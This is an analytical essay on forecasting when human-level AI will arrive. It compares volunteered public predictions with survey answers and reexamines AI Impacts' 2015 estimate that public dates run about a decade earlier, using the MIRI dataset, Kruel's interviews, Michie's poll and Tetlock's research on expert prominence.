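# Public Statements and Survey Answers as Sources of AI Arrival Dates

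## What separates a public statement from a survey answer

For more than fifty years, people have tried to predict when machines will match humans across intellectual work, a milestone usually given the loose name "human-level AI". These predictions come mainly from public statements, where people volunteer a date in a book, article, talk, post or interview, and from surveys, where people give a date because an organiser asked for one. The dates in public statements tend to be earlier.

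Two forecasts from 2026 show the contrast. On 31 August Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, wrote on X that AI would be able to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reprints the post and doubts it in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026). In September the research group AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey of AI researchers. The 1,580 respondents gave AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, according to the Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026).

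The fifteen-year gap between Musk's forecast of 2027 and the AI Impacts survey's 2042 is a poor measure of how public statements differ from survey answers. Musk left out physical work, while the survey question covered every task. AI Impacts collected its answers in December 2024, twenty months before Musk's post. The survey date is also the middle answer from a large group rather than one person's forecast.

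A public statement is a dated prediction that a named person volunteers. A survey answer is a date or probability that someone gives in reply to a set question put to many people. Survey organisers usually report the answers without names. AI Impacts compared the two and estimated that survey dates were roughly a decade later. Its public statements came from the MIRI dataset, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter compiled for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and AI Impacts later edited down from 95 entries to 65.

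### Five differences

Public statements are collected as they are found, without sampling. The MIRI dataset contains those its compilers and editors came across, so it omits researchers who never chose to talk about dates. By contrast, survey organisers start from a list of people to contact. For the 2023 round, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group wrote to every author it could contact from six leading publication venues, around 20,000 people. It described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", paid respondents and heard back from 15%.

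Survey answers also depend on where the respondents are recruited. Gruetzemacher (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, found that the conference at which respondents answered had a significant effect on every forecast, and that people at a conference on human-level AI expected it sooner. According to Portfolio, the 2024 survey probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts took its addresses. Many of the best-known public statements come from those companies.

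A person who volunteers a date has also already decided that it is worth announcing, whereas a survey respondent is answering an emailed request. In *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts says it expected this to matter because voluntary statements should come disproportionately from people with "exciting things to say or strong agendas".

Whether a forecast is attributed to a named person is separate from whether it was prompted, though the two usually go together. In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025, and Marcus can hold him to that date. Nobody can do the same with a survey respondent whose answer is reported only as part of a median.

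Speakers also choose their own milestone and can change it. Musk's 2024 guess was about AI "smarter than any one human", and his 2026 post was about all digital tasks. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* reports that he declared on 22 November 2026 that superintelligence had arrived, but did not identify the system he meant. Marcus treats the 2024 guess and the 2026 post as one prediction with a postponed date, which is a fair interpretation but not the only possible one.

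Each survey asks all its respondents about the same milestone, but organisers define that milestone differently from one survey to the next. The definitions in AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) run from "Passing the Turing test" to machines that can "simulate every aspect of human intelligence". A survey can therefore produce early dates too. In October 2026 the outlet Cybernews polled 103 researchers about a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% said such a system already exists and another 24.3% expected one within two years.

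The last difference is that survey respondents mostly give numbers, while someone has to convert a public speaker's sentences into a year.

### From a sentence to a year

Four quantities are easy to confuse.

- The median date belongs to a group. It is the year by which half the members expect arrival. In a survey that the World Economic Forum's *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (2023) charts, half of the experts gave a date before 2061, so the median date is 2061.
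- A person's own 50% year is the year by which that one person gives AI an even chance. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, told an interviewer in 2011 that human-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, as TIME recounts.
- The minimum probable year, or minPY, is the earliest year at which a statement implies that AI is more likely than not. "AI will obviously exist before 3000AD" gives a minPY of 3000.
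- The maximum improbable year, or maxIY, is the latest year at which a statement implies that AI is less likely than not. "AI will not be here by 2080" gives a maxIY of 2080 and no minPY.

A plain forecast such as "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both minPY and maxIY. AI Impacts devised the two terms because most people in the MIRI dataset did not give probabilities.

Both terms describe what a sentence implies, and the speaker may well believe something stronger. Someone who is sure of AI before the year 3000 presumably gives it a 50% chance long before then. So if the speaker is sincere and the coder has understood the sentence, the minPY can be later than the speaker's 50% year but never earlier. Survey respondents often state their 50% year outright. This mismatch makes public statements look later than the beliefs behind them, so it cannot explain why they come out earlier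 than surveys.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who analysed the dataset before AI Impacts did, instead turned each statement into a single "median" year. Their rule can place a prediction of AI "within about 100 years" 50 years earlier than a prediction of AI "in about 100 years", though the two probably mean much the same. Both predictions have the same minPY. Across the edited dataset, the median is 2030 under Armstrong and Sotala's rule, 2037 for minPY and 2033 for maxIY.

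A year in a headline may not be anyone's median (50%) year. The scenario *AI 2027* is named after the year its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought most likely. By the time it came out, his median for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. That gap is small, but the most likely year can be well before the median for a forecaster who sees a long tail of late outcomes.

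Some survey answers have the same problem. Three of the older surveys asked for a predicted date without mentioning probability, and AI Impacts considers it unclear whether those answers mean the year by which respondents thought arrival was 50% likely. In its own survey, AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to give either a probability for each of several fixed years or a year for each of several fixed probabilities.

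### Cases in between

The five differences usually travel together, but they can come apart. The table sets four mixed cases between the two pure ones.

| Case | Who picks the speaker | Volunteered | Named | Who words the milestone | What year it yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical public statement | The speaker | Yes | Yes | The speaker | Whatever a coder infers |
| Podcast guest, asked for a date | The host | No | Yes | Host and guest, loosely | Usually what a coder infers |
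| Kruel interview | The interviewer | No | Yes | The interviewer | A 50% year, from those who gave one |
| Public bet | The bettors | Yes | Yes | Both bettors | A bound for each side |
| Named member of a forecasting panel | The organiser | No | Yes | The organiser | A 50% year |
| Typical survey answer | The organiser | No | No | The organiser | Usually a 50% year |

A podcast guest's answer to a direct question about dates belongs with the public statements. The guest has not volunteered it, but that is the only difference from a survey answer that the format clearly removes. The guest is still named, the milestone is still loosely defined, and a listener still has to work out what "around 2028" means. There is also still selection, because hosts choose the guests and like those with something to say. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, lists "Why he expects AGI around 2028"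 among the topics of the conversation (AGI is artificial general intelligence). Legg gave the same year in 2011, and he told TIME that he had first made the prediction long before that. For Legg, at least, the change of setting does not seem to have moved the date. But he was named both times, so the comparison doesn't show what he would have written on an anonymous form.

The Kruel interviews are harder to classify as public statements or survey answers. From 2011 Alexander Kruel, a contributor to the community blog LessWrong, emailed experts a set list of questions and published the replies under their names. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) preserves his template. The subject line includes the phrase "possible risks from artificial intelligence", and in the message Kruel asks for permission to publish and lists the people who have already taken part. In the latest version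 of the opening question, he asks for the years by which the expert would assign a 10%, 50% and 90% chance to AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, assuming no global catastrophe halts progress.

Kruel interviewed 37 experts, and 20 answered that question in full. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* gives their median years as 2025, 2035 and 2070.

This format removes three of the differences: Kruel did the asking, he set the wording, and the full answers need no conversion. The answers still carry names, however. Publication mattered to at least some of those involved, since IIIM, an Icelandic research institute, promoted the replies of Kristinn Thorisson and John Laird on its website in *Experts’ Answers to Kruel’s Questions on the Risks of AI*. Kruel chose whom to approach, but his recipients had more reason to select themselves in or out than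 those who received AI Impacts' vague invitation, because his subject line was about risk and he asked to publish the replies.

AI Impacts has not settled on a classification for Kruel's interviews. Its *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* (2017) lists them as surveys, while its dataset page puts them "somewhere between statements and surveys" and counts them as both. The MIRI dataset includes 27 of the experts Kruel interviewed, among them 10 AGI researchers (people working directly towards general intelligence) and 13 other AI researchers. For predictions made since 2000, the dataset page counts 13 AGI researchers and 16 other AI researchers. If both counts refer to the same version of the data, 23 of those 29 researchers were answering Kruel's email rather than volunteering a date, so the dataset is a much weaker sample of volunteered dates from working researchers than its description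 suggests.

People who make public bets, like those who make public statements, are named and choose to speak. But a bet has to be worded more precisely, because two people cannot settle it without agreeing on what counts as winning. A bet also converts to a year differently. At even odds, someone who bets that AI will arrive by 2027 has in effect given a minPY of 2027, and the person who bets against it has given a maxIY of 2027. Money also makes a careless date more expensive, although a rich bettor may find the publicity worth the price. Marcus offered to bet Musk a million dollars on each of the two predictions and got no response. The unanswered offer is further evidence of Marcus's view but hardly any evidence of Musk's.

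A forecasting panel that published each member's answers by name would differ from an anonymous panel only in that respect, so comparing the two on the same questions would be useful. The forecasts in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) are unusually precise, but they are still public statements, because Kokotajlo and his colleagues choose their own milestone and publish on their own initiative. In the update, Kokotajlo moves his median for a carefully defined milestone, the automation of coding at an AI company, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

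### Three explanations for earlier public dates

Suppose five researchers privately think there is a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every job by 2030, 2040, 2050, 2060 and 2070, respectively. An anonymous survey of all five would give a median date of 2050. There are at least three ways their public statements could have a median of 2040 instead.

Public statements from a group of five people can give earlier dates than their survey answers for several reasons. Perhaps only the three who expect the earliest dates speak publicly, and they do so honestly. This is a selection effect, which changes the sample. Or all five may speak, but each names a year ten years earlier than the one they believe because an early date brings attention or investment. This is shading, which changes the stated date. Or all five may speak honestly about machines that can do every desk job, which they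 expect ten years before machines that can do every job. In that case, the wording changes what the date means. A coder's rule for turning sentences into years can also change what the date means, even when the speaker's wording does not.

The same motive can produce more than one of these effects. Legg told TIME that many people used to find talk of AGI arriving soon "completely bonkers". A researcher who fears that reaction might name a later year, which is shading, or keep quiet, which produces a selection effect. AI Impacts' own account, in which people advertise "their more surprising views", mainly describes selection, because it does not require anyone to misreport a belief.

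A ten-year gap between two medians cannot show whether selection, shading or wording caused it. Comparing the same people's public statements with their anonymous survey answers could. If selection explains the whole gap, each person gives the same year in both settings. If people shade their public answers, their years change when they answer the same question anonymously. If the gap comes from wording, it should disappear once public speakers and survey respondents answer an identical question and the same rule is used to convert their replies into dates.

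## The AI Impacts comparison and the size of the gap

In 2013, two years before AI Impacts published its comparison, Kaj Sotala made a simpler one. He suspected that experts who volunteer predictions give earlier dates than experts whom someone else selects and asks, so he compared the public statements in the MIRI dataset with one old opinion poll. Stuart Armstrong reported the result on Sotala's behalf in a short post, *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*.

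### Michie's poll and Sotala's comparison

In the 1972 poll, 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence estimated how many years remained before a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Michie (1973) reported their answers in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, but only as a sample of opinion, because he thought nobody yet had an objective basis for predicting the field's progress. He wrote so little about the method that AI Impacts, in *Michie Survey*, could not tell whether he had run the poll himself.

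Sotala's counts from the poll add up to 63, so four of the 67 apparently skipped this question.

| Answer in Michie's poll | Experts | Share of the 63 | Public statements that Sotala put in the same group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 | 0% | Less than 7½ years away |
| 10 years | 1 | 2% | 7½ to 15 years away |
| 20 years | 16 | 25% | 15 to 35 years away |
| 50 years | 20 | 32% | 35 to 50 years away |
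| More than 50 years | 26 | 41% | More than 50 years away |

The middle expert of the 63 chose 50 years, which makes the median date 2022.

Armstrong and Sotala had earlier graphed the public statements in five-year steps, but Michie's answers fell into a few broad groups. That difference alone could have made the two sets look different, so Sotala assigned each public statement to the nearest of Michie's answers, which gave the groups in the last column. The boundary of 35 years, for example, is halfway between 20 and 50. After the regrouping, the public statements still gave clearly earlier dates than the poll.

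His rule always counts a public statement of 55 years as "more than 50", but an expert who thought 55 might have chosen 50. This difference puts some statements in the latest group, which works against Sotala's finding and so makes it a little more believable.

A bigger worry is that the experts seem to have had few answers to choose from. Katja Grace of AI Impacts points out in *Michie and overoptimism* (2015) that people who would have said 35 years may have rounded up to 50. Her caution applies to the median of 50 years as much as to Sotala's comparison.

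AI Impacts raised a different objection, that most of the public statements came from recent decades while the survey data came entirely from the early 1970s. It thought the circumstances were too different for the comparison to reveal much about surveys and statements themselves. People in 2005 might name different dates from people in 1972 simply because 33 years had passed.

But the mismatch in period probably made Sotala's difference look too small. The edited MIRI dataset has six public statements from before 1980, and according to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, all six put AI less than 30 years away. The median distance across the whole dataset is 30 years. If early statements were like the rest, each would have an even chance of falling below the median, and the chance of all six doing so would be (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%. So the people who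 volunteered predictions before 1980 seem to have been unusually optimistic, and Michie's respondents, with their median of 50 years, were at least 20 years more cautious. That difference is big, but it depends on six people, and it could shrink to about five years if the experts in the middle of Michie's poll really meant 35 years.

Sotala called the poll a single data point. He had left out surveys taken at AGI conferences because he regarded the people who attend them as extremely self-selected. AI Impacts used two such surveys, which gave it more data to compare but weakened the contrast between people who volunteer predictions and people who are asked for them.

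### From 95 predictions to 65

The statements needed some cleaning before AI Impacts could compare them with the surveys. For a fair comparison, both also had to come from roughly the same years and the same kinds of people.

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) draws on a literature search by Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, who went back to the 1950s and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. For a range, he used the midpoint, rounded down. If a prediction gave a year by which AI had a 50% chance of arriving, he used that year. If someone gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligent AI, he used that date without correcting it. For a collection of expert opinions, he used the median expert's date.

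That last rule let whole surveys, such as Michie's poll, into the dataset as if each were one person's statement. Grace also noticed that a survey listed under Firschein and Coles appears to be an accidental duplicate of Michie's poll, since those two had mentioned it in a paper. Statements can't be properly compared with surveys while the dataset counts some surveys as statements.

AI Impacts therefore removed the summary results of large surveys. It also removed:

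- duplicate records of the same prediction from different sources;
- repeat predictions that one person had made within ten years;
- data that someone had collected in a biased way, where it could not correct the bias;
- entries that did not seem to be about general AI.

AI Impacts added some predictions that Wang and Potter had missed, bringing the total to 65. Under Armstrong's rule, the median stayed at 2030 after the edit, while the mean rose from 2040 to 2046. AI Impacts puts little weight on the means because a few extreme predictions strongly affect them.

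The comparison also required sorting people by profession, and AI Impacts could not have relied on the earlier analysis for this. Armstrong and Sotala had reported that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a misread column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded how someone had reached a prediction, and one possible entry was "expert authority". Armstrong and Sotala had apparently treated the 62 predictions with that entry as the experts' and the other 33 as the non-experts'. At least five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were counted in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala both agreed that there had been an error.

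AI Impacts instead sorted people by their apparent research areas into AGI researchers, other AI researchers, futurists and everyone else. It admits that the categories are ambiguous. The statements made since 2000 came from 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, 6 futurists and 6 others. These 41 people supply nearly all the public-statement figures in the comparison.

### The seven rows

AI Impacts published the result in May 2015. For each survey, it decided which category most respondents belonged to, then subtracted the median minPY of public statements in that category from the survey's median. For a survey of AGI researchers with a median of 2040, the calculation is 2040 − 2033 = +7. A positive number means the survey's median was later.

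For surveys with a mixture of respondents, AI Impacts checked whether the survey result fell between the medians of public statements from two categories.

| Survey | Survey median | Median in public statements, by category | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel's AI researchers | 2062 | 2051 (AI researchers) | +11 |
| Kruel's AGI researchers | 2031 | 2033 (AGI researchers) | −2 |
| AGI-09 | 2040 | 2033 (AGI researchers) | +7 |
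| FHI | 2050 | 2033 (AGI researchers) to 2062 (Other) | In range |
| Klein | 2050 | 2030 (futurists) to 2062 (Other) | In range |
| AI@50 | 2056 | 2051 (AI researchers) to 2062 (Other) | In range |
| Bainbridge | 2085 | 2062 (Other) | +23 |

The first two rows come from Kruel's email interviews, which AI Impacts split by profession. The AI researchers he interviewed gave later dates than AI researchers did in public statements, while the AGI researchers he interviewed gave slightly earlier ones.

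Twenty-one people answered a survey at AGI-09, a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. They gave dates for four milestones, and AI Impacts used their dates for a machine passing the Turing test. AI Impacts warns that some people take passing the test to mean only holding a normal conversation, which would be much easier than achieving human-level AI.

The FHI row comes from a 2011 conference on the impacts of AGI held by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group in Oxford. Of those attending, 35 people (41%) responded, and fewer than half of them did related technical work. AI Impacts therefore compared them with both AGI researchers and the "Other" category. Their median of 2050 is 17 years later than the AGI researchers' public statements and 12 years earlier than the others'. The "In range" result is weak evidence that surveys and statements agree, because the median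 differs from both groups' statements by more than a decade.

Bruce Klein's 2007 survey had by far the most respondents and the least control over who they were. Klein, a futurist, asked online, "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?" and, according to AI Impacts, received 888 answers from "friends" of an unspecified kind. The AI@50 survey was a seemingly informal poll of people at a 2006 conference. According to AI Impacts, 41% of respondents thought it would take more than 50 years for computers to "simulate every aspect of human intelligence".

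The last and largest difference comes from William Bainbridge's 2005 survey of 26 technology experts who had contributed to reports on how nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science might converge. AI Impacts found that few of them worked in AI. The ones it looked up included a division director at the US National Science Foundation and someone from a Hewlett-Packard laboratory. The 26 experts gave dates for having the computing power and knowledge to build machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain". The corresponding "Other" group for public statements consisted of six people who had in common only that they fitted no other category.

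### What the rows add up to

The four rows with a number in the AI Impacts table add up to 39 years, so their average is +9.75 years, or about a decade. If the three "in range" rows count as zero, the average across all seven falls to +5.6 years. AI Impacts did not calculate these averages itself.

Counting "in range" as zero is crude, but using a more careful value makes little difference. Measured from the middle of each range, the values are +2.5 for FHI, +4 for Klein and −0.5 for AI@50, and the average of all seven rows is +6.4.

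AI Impacts gives several estimates of the gap. Alongside the table, it puts the gap "on the order of a decade". On the page that summarises the finding, it first gives "roughly a decade", then a range of zero to two decades, and concludes that bias probably makes the median public statement less than a decade early. *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, also by AI Impacts, gives "less than a decade, at a very rough estimate".

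These descriptions are closer than they look. "Roughly a decade" matches the average of the four numeric rows, and "less than a decade" matches the average of all seven. Zero to two decades is about the spread of the individual rows, which run from −2 to +23. The lower averages are the better summary because leaving out the "in range" rows drops exactly the surveys that did not differ clearly from the statements.

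Even the direction of the gap is uncertain. Three of the four numeric rows are positive, but at least three would be positive 31% of the time if surveys were equally likely to come out earlier or later. AI Impacts called the comparison rough and non-rigorous, said it had looked only briefly into who took part in each survey, and intended the result as a ballpark figure.

### The same people on both sides

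The table lists Kruel's interviews as surveys, but they also supply a large part of the public statements. As the previous section calculated, 10 of the 13 AGI researchers and 13 of the 16 other AI researchers with statements since 2000 were probably his interviewees. AI Impacts also lists one futurist and three people outside its professional categories among the interviewees in the dataset. So about 27 of the 41 recent statements were replies to Kruel.

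This makes the first row of the table very odd. It gives a median of 2062 for AI researchers in Kruel's interviews and 2051 for AI researchers in public statements, but most of the second group are Kruel's AI researchers. In most cases, the date counted in both groups comes from the same reply to the same email, not from a survey answer and an earlier date announced elsewhere.

The 11 years must therefore come from the few people who are in only one of the two groups, or from differences in how AI Impacts handled the replies. The dataset includes all 20 interviewees who answered Kruel's question in full and seven more whose answers were detailed enough to code. If AI Impacts took the survey median from the full answers only, adding a few partial answers and three outside statements was enough to shift the median by 11 years. That is quite possible with so few people, some of whose dates are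 decades apart. The row is a useful measure of how much these medians move by accident, which is as much as the gap AI Impacts was trying to measure.

The overlap also affects the AGI-09 row, although nothing suggests that Kruel's interviewees answered that survey. Ten of the 13 AGI researchers in the comparison group were answering Kruel, so the +7 is mainly a difference between people who filled in a survey at a conference and people who replied to an emailed question. It has little to do with people who chose to announce a date.

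Like AI Impacts, the grant-maker Coefficient Giving depended on Kruel's interviews. It reports in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* that about 70% of the individual forecasts it graphed came from the earliest AI scientists, a tight-knit set of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and Kruel's interviewees. In the early 2010s, there were few recent public statements from working researchers to draw on.

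### 2062 or 2101

The Bainbridge row contributes 23 of the 39 years in the four numeric rows. It depends on a median of 2062 for public statements in the "Other" category. AI Impacts gives the median for "Other" statements since 2000 as 2101 in a separate table of category medians on the same page. The two tables give the same medians for the remaining three categories.

With 2101, Bainbridge's respondents are 16 years earlier than the comparable public statements instead of 23 years later. The differences in the four numeric rows are then +11, −2, +7 and −16 years, which add up to zero.

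AI Impacts does not explain the discrepancy, and both numbers are still in the wiki copy of the page, which it last updated in December 2020. One possible reason is that 2062 includes the three "Other" statements from before 2000. Their median was 2036, so the median of all nine would have to fall between 2036 and 2101. If so, 2101 is the right number for this comparison, because the table uses only statements since 2000 for everyone else. AI Impacts may instead have changed the dataset between making the two tables. It warns readers that it kept editing and that the descriptions may not match the current data.

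Either way, a median from six people like these is fragile, because it lies halfway between the third and fourth dates. Grace includes an analysis by Armstrong in which half of the "Other" predictions are for dates more than 75 years away, while only 13% are for dates 10 to 25 years away. When half of a group expects AI this century and the other half expects it later, adding or removing one person can move the median by decades.

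The choice also affects the three "in range" rows, which all use the "Other" median as the top of the range. Raising that median to 2101 keeps the surveys inside the range but leaves them well below its middle. The next table repeats the arithmetic with each number.

| Rows included | Average gap if "Other" is 2062 | Average gap if "Other" is 2101 |
|---|---|---|
| The four numeric rows | +9.8 | 0.0 |
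| All seven, "in range" as zero | +5.6 | 0.0 |
| All seven, measured from the middle of each range | +6.4 | −7.5 |
| All except Kruel's two rows, "in range" as zero | +6.0 | −1.8 |
| Only the three rows that do not use "Other" | +5.3 | +5.3 |

Only the last line does not depend on the disputed number, but two of its three rows are Kruel's. The remaining row, AGI-09, covers 21 people at one conference, whose arrival date is 7 years later than that of 13 AGI researchers.

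### Errors that hide part of the gap

Some of the table's other problems make the gap look too small. The AI@50 median of 2056 is a minimum, because the median answer was "more than 50 years" and AI Impacts entered it as 2006 plus 50. If the true median were 2070, for example, the survey would be later than both of its comparison groups under the 2062 figure, and the row would no longer be "in range".

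Klein's 2050 has the opposite problem. AI Impacts lists the median answer as 2030–2050, and the table uses the latest year. The earliest, 2030, would still be just inside the range, so the label holds either way. But the gap, measured from the middle of Klein's range, could be anywhere from +4 to −16 years.

As AI Impacts recognised, the coding of public statements also makes any gap look smaller than it is, because a minPY can be later than the speaker's real 50% year. Correcting this would make the dates from public statements earlier.

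The correction may be modest, though, because about half of the statements since 2000 come from the 20 people who answered Kruel in full, and they gave an explicit 50% year. The correction applies only to the other half, and nobody can tell how much earlier those speakers' real 50% years were.

The gap also depends on when people made their predictions. AI Impacts pooled all statements since 2000, but Bainbridge's respondents answered in 2005 and most of the comparison statements come from Kruel's interviews in 2011 and 2012. AI Impacts found a correlation of only 0.13 between the date of a statement and the predicted number of years until AI, so people seem to place AI about equally far away whenever they make the prediction. A group that always expects AI in 50 years will name 2055 in 2005 and 2061 in 2011. An older survey therefore looks a few years too early beside newer statements, and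 counting years from when people answered would increase the gap for Bainbridge, AI@50 and Klein.

Where these corrections can be estimated, each changes the result by a few years, while the choice between 2062 and 2101 changes the Bainbridge row by 39 years. The table is therefore compatible with no gap or with a gap of a decade or somewhat more. A gap of several decades between similar people looks unlikely, since even the row most favourable to a gap reaches only +23 years.

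### From a gap to a bias

AI Impacts wanted to know how far public statements mislead people who rely on them. AI Impacts gets from the difference between medians to an answer in four steps:

1. Several pressures make early predictions more likely to reach the public than late ones.
2. Most of these pressures are much weaker in surveys.
3. There is no other known reason for surveys and public statements to give different dates.
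4. So the difference between their medians is a measure of the pressures, and it is less than a decade.

For the first step, AI Impacts describes five pressures. People tend to say what they think others don't already believe. For example, "homeopathy works" gets more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work", though most people probably don't believe in it. People also worry more about things that are close, so someone who expects AI in ten years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and publishers have more reason to print it. Two more pressures come from failing to record people who say that AI will *not* arrive by a certain date. Finally, people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to enter the field and become experts.

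These are plausible, but they do not all favour early dates. AI Impacts concedes that the wish to say something surprising should bring out very late predictions as well as very early ones. The dataset has many of both. In Armstrong's analysis, which Grace published, 36% of predictions are 10 to 25 years away and 22% are more than 75 years away. This wish makes the median earlier only if it draws in more people with early predictions than with late ones. The argument about worry is stronger here because worry should favour only early dates.

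Expert optimism is a special case because AI Impacts does not claim that surveys reduce it. If people who choose to work in AI tend to predict dates that are too early, they will do so in both surveys and public statements. Subtracting one from the other would cancel this shared bias, so the gap could be zero even if both sources were decades too early.

For the second step, AI Impacts argues that it is normal to answer a survey when you receive one. Answering takes little effort, and people usually decide whether to take part before they see the question about AI. Surveys are also a poor place to promote a view because the answers are anonymous. A larger share of people answer surveys than volunteer predictions, which leaves less room for selection.

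This describes a survey of a whole profession well, but it fits the seven rows less well. Kruel's interviewees gave their names and knew the subject beforehand. Klein's respondents were acquaintances of an AGI enthusiast. The AGI-09 and FHI respondents had travelled to conferences about AGI, which was Sotala's reason for excluding such surveys. If these surveys attracted the same people who like to make public predictions, the pressures could be considerably stronger than the gap suggests.

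The weakest step is the claim that nothing else separates the two sources. AI Impacts says only that it is unaware of other reasons, but its conclusion depends on there being none. The table itself contains some. Bainbridge's government technologists and the six "Other" speakers are different sorts of people. A machine that passes the Turing test may come long before one that is functionally equivalent to a human brain, and speakers had their own milestones in mind. Surveys with few answer options, like Michie's, can also push a median later. In the first Kruel row, the two groups differ by 11 years even though they are made up mostly of the same people giving the same replies, so publication pressures can explain almost none of that difference.

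A difference between medians can also understate an effect. Suppose that publication pressures make the dates in public statements 15 years too early, and that reading the statements as minPYs moves those dates 8 years later. The measured gap would be 7 years, and AI Impacts' reasoning would put the bias at less than a decade when it was 15 years. So the conclusion of "less than a decade" depends on no other cause widening or narrowing the gap.

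The case that some bias exists is stronger than the case for its size, because it doesn't depend on the table. People with startling predictions are probably more likely to publish them. But AI Impacts' data from 2015 support an estimate of "less than a decade" for the size of the bias only slightly better than they would support a guess of five or fifteen years.

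## Who speaks in public and who answers surveys

Even if everyone is honest, people who speak in public may expect AI sooner than people who answer surveys. AI Impacts describes three filters that could cause this difference. People like to state views that they think others lack, people who expect AI soon are more concerned about it, and publishers choose what to print. These filters differ in strength, and one may not favour early dates.

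### Surprise, concern and editorial choice

People who want to surprise others publicly give very late dates as well as very early ones, so their effect on the median depends on whether more of them give late dates or early ones.

If researchers speak publicly mainly when their views are surprising, public statements may well skew towards late dates. Imagine a field in which the median researcher expects AI in 35 years and about two thirds of researchers expect it in 16 to 78 years. If only those who differed from the median by more than 20 years spoke up, about 14% of the field would announce dates less than 15 years away and 29% would announce dates more than 55 years away. The median public statement would then be much later than the survey median. If people instead found "half as long" exactly as surprising as "twice as long", equal numbers would speak up at each end. So the wish to surprise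 cannot by itself explain early public dates.

Concern is a better candidate because it favours only early dates. A series of interviews from 2026 shows how it can affect who speaks, though the subject was risk rather than dates. Palisade Research, a non-profit, filmed interviews with 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and has released 12. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that the sample is not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those who agreed mostly had something to say, and a disproportionate number came from safety teams.

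One of Palisade's interviewees, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. According to Portfolio, only 26% of respondents to AI Impacts' 2024 survey gave a chance of 25% or more, even though the question also covered a permanent and severe loss of human power. But another interviewee, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, said at least 10%, and the survey's median was 10%. Palisade's method brought in at least one person with an unusually high estimate, but not every interviewee was an outlier.

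Editors and hosts then choose among the people willing to speak. Cook (2009) points out in *Three reasons expert predictions are often wrong* that an expert who thinks carefully and concludes that things will go on as before is unlikely to appear in the press. Cook distinguishes this selection from the temptation it creates for experts to make sensational predictions. Selection could produce early public dates even if every expert resisted that temptation.

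### Tetlock's experts

The best-known evidence on which experts become prominent comes from politics and economics. Philip Tetlock, a professor of psychology and political science, collected forecasts from experts for almost 20 years and then checked them against what happened. According to Collins in *Expert Political judgment*, participants rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes for each event from 0 to 10, for example whether a government would retain, lose or strengthen its position after the next election. A newspaper column quoted by Marquette Law School says the project covered 284 experts and some 82,000 predictions.

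According to the column, only fame consistently predicted experts' accuracy, and the more famous experts were less accurate. Doctorates, years of experience and access to classified information made almost no difference.

*Expert political judgment* (Tetlock, 2006) reports that experts who tended to argue "on the one hand" and "on the other" were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less prominent (0.28). The link with prominence is modest. Squaring 0.28 gives about 0.08, so this style of thinking accounts for roughly 8% of the variation in how prominent the experts were.

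Tetlock thinks the media may select overconfident experts because they are more quotable, and that these experts may also select themselves by seeking more attention. His design is well suited to finding these selection effects because famous and obscure experts answered the same questions for the same researcher. The difference between the two groups cannot come from famous experts choosing easier or vaguer questions. It could still come partly from habit, if people who have learned to overclaim on television also do so when they answer a researcher's questions.

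Overconfidence and expecting change soon are different traits, but they overlapped in Tetlock's data. The worst over-claimers in his *The Problem with Punditry* are "boomsters", who expected big improvements within ten years, and "doomsters", who expected collapses. Boomsters gave a 65% probability to scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and doomsters gave 70% to scenarios that came true 12% of the time. Tetlock asks readers to imagine a media executive choosing between an expert who expects more of the same and one who keeps viewers in suspense.

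A preference for both boomsters and doomsters need not push political forecasts in one direction, but it probably pushes AI forecasts toward early dates. Predictions that AI will end poverty or end humanity are both more gripping if it arrives soon, while "more of the same" means a late date. But a confident claim that machines will never think can also make good television.

Tetlock's result supports the idea that editorial choice exists, but it can't be used to estimate how many years that choice moves AI dates. His experts forecast elections, growth and wars, and the correlations concern their style of thinking, not the dates they named. One famous success would not change the result. As Tetlock explained in WNYC Studios' *the guessing game*, experts with one big idea make a disproportionate share of the most far-sighted predictions but are less accurate on average.

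### How much selection a decade needs

A small difference in people's willingness to speak can move the median by a decade. The following calculation uses invented beliefs to show why.

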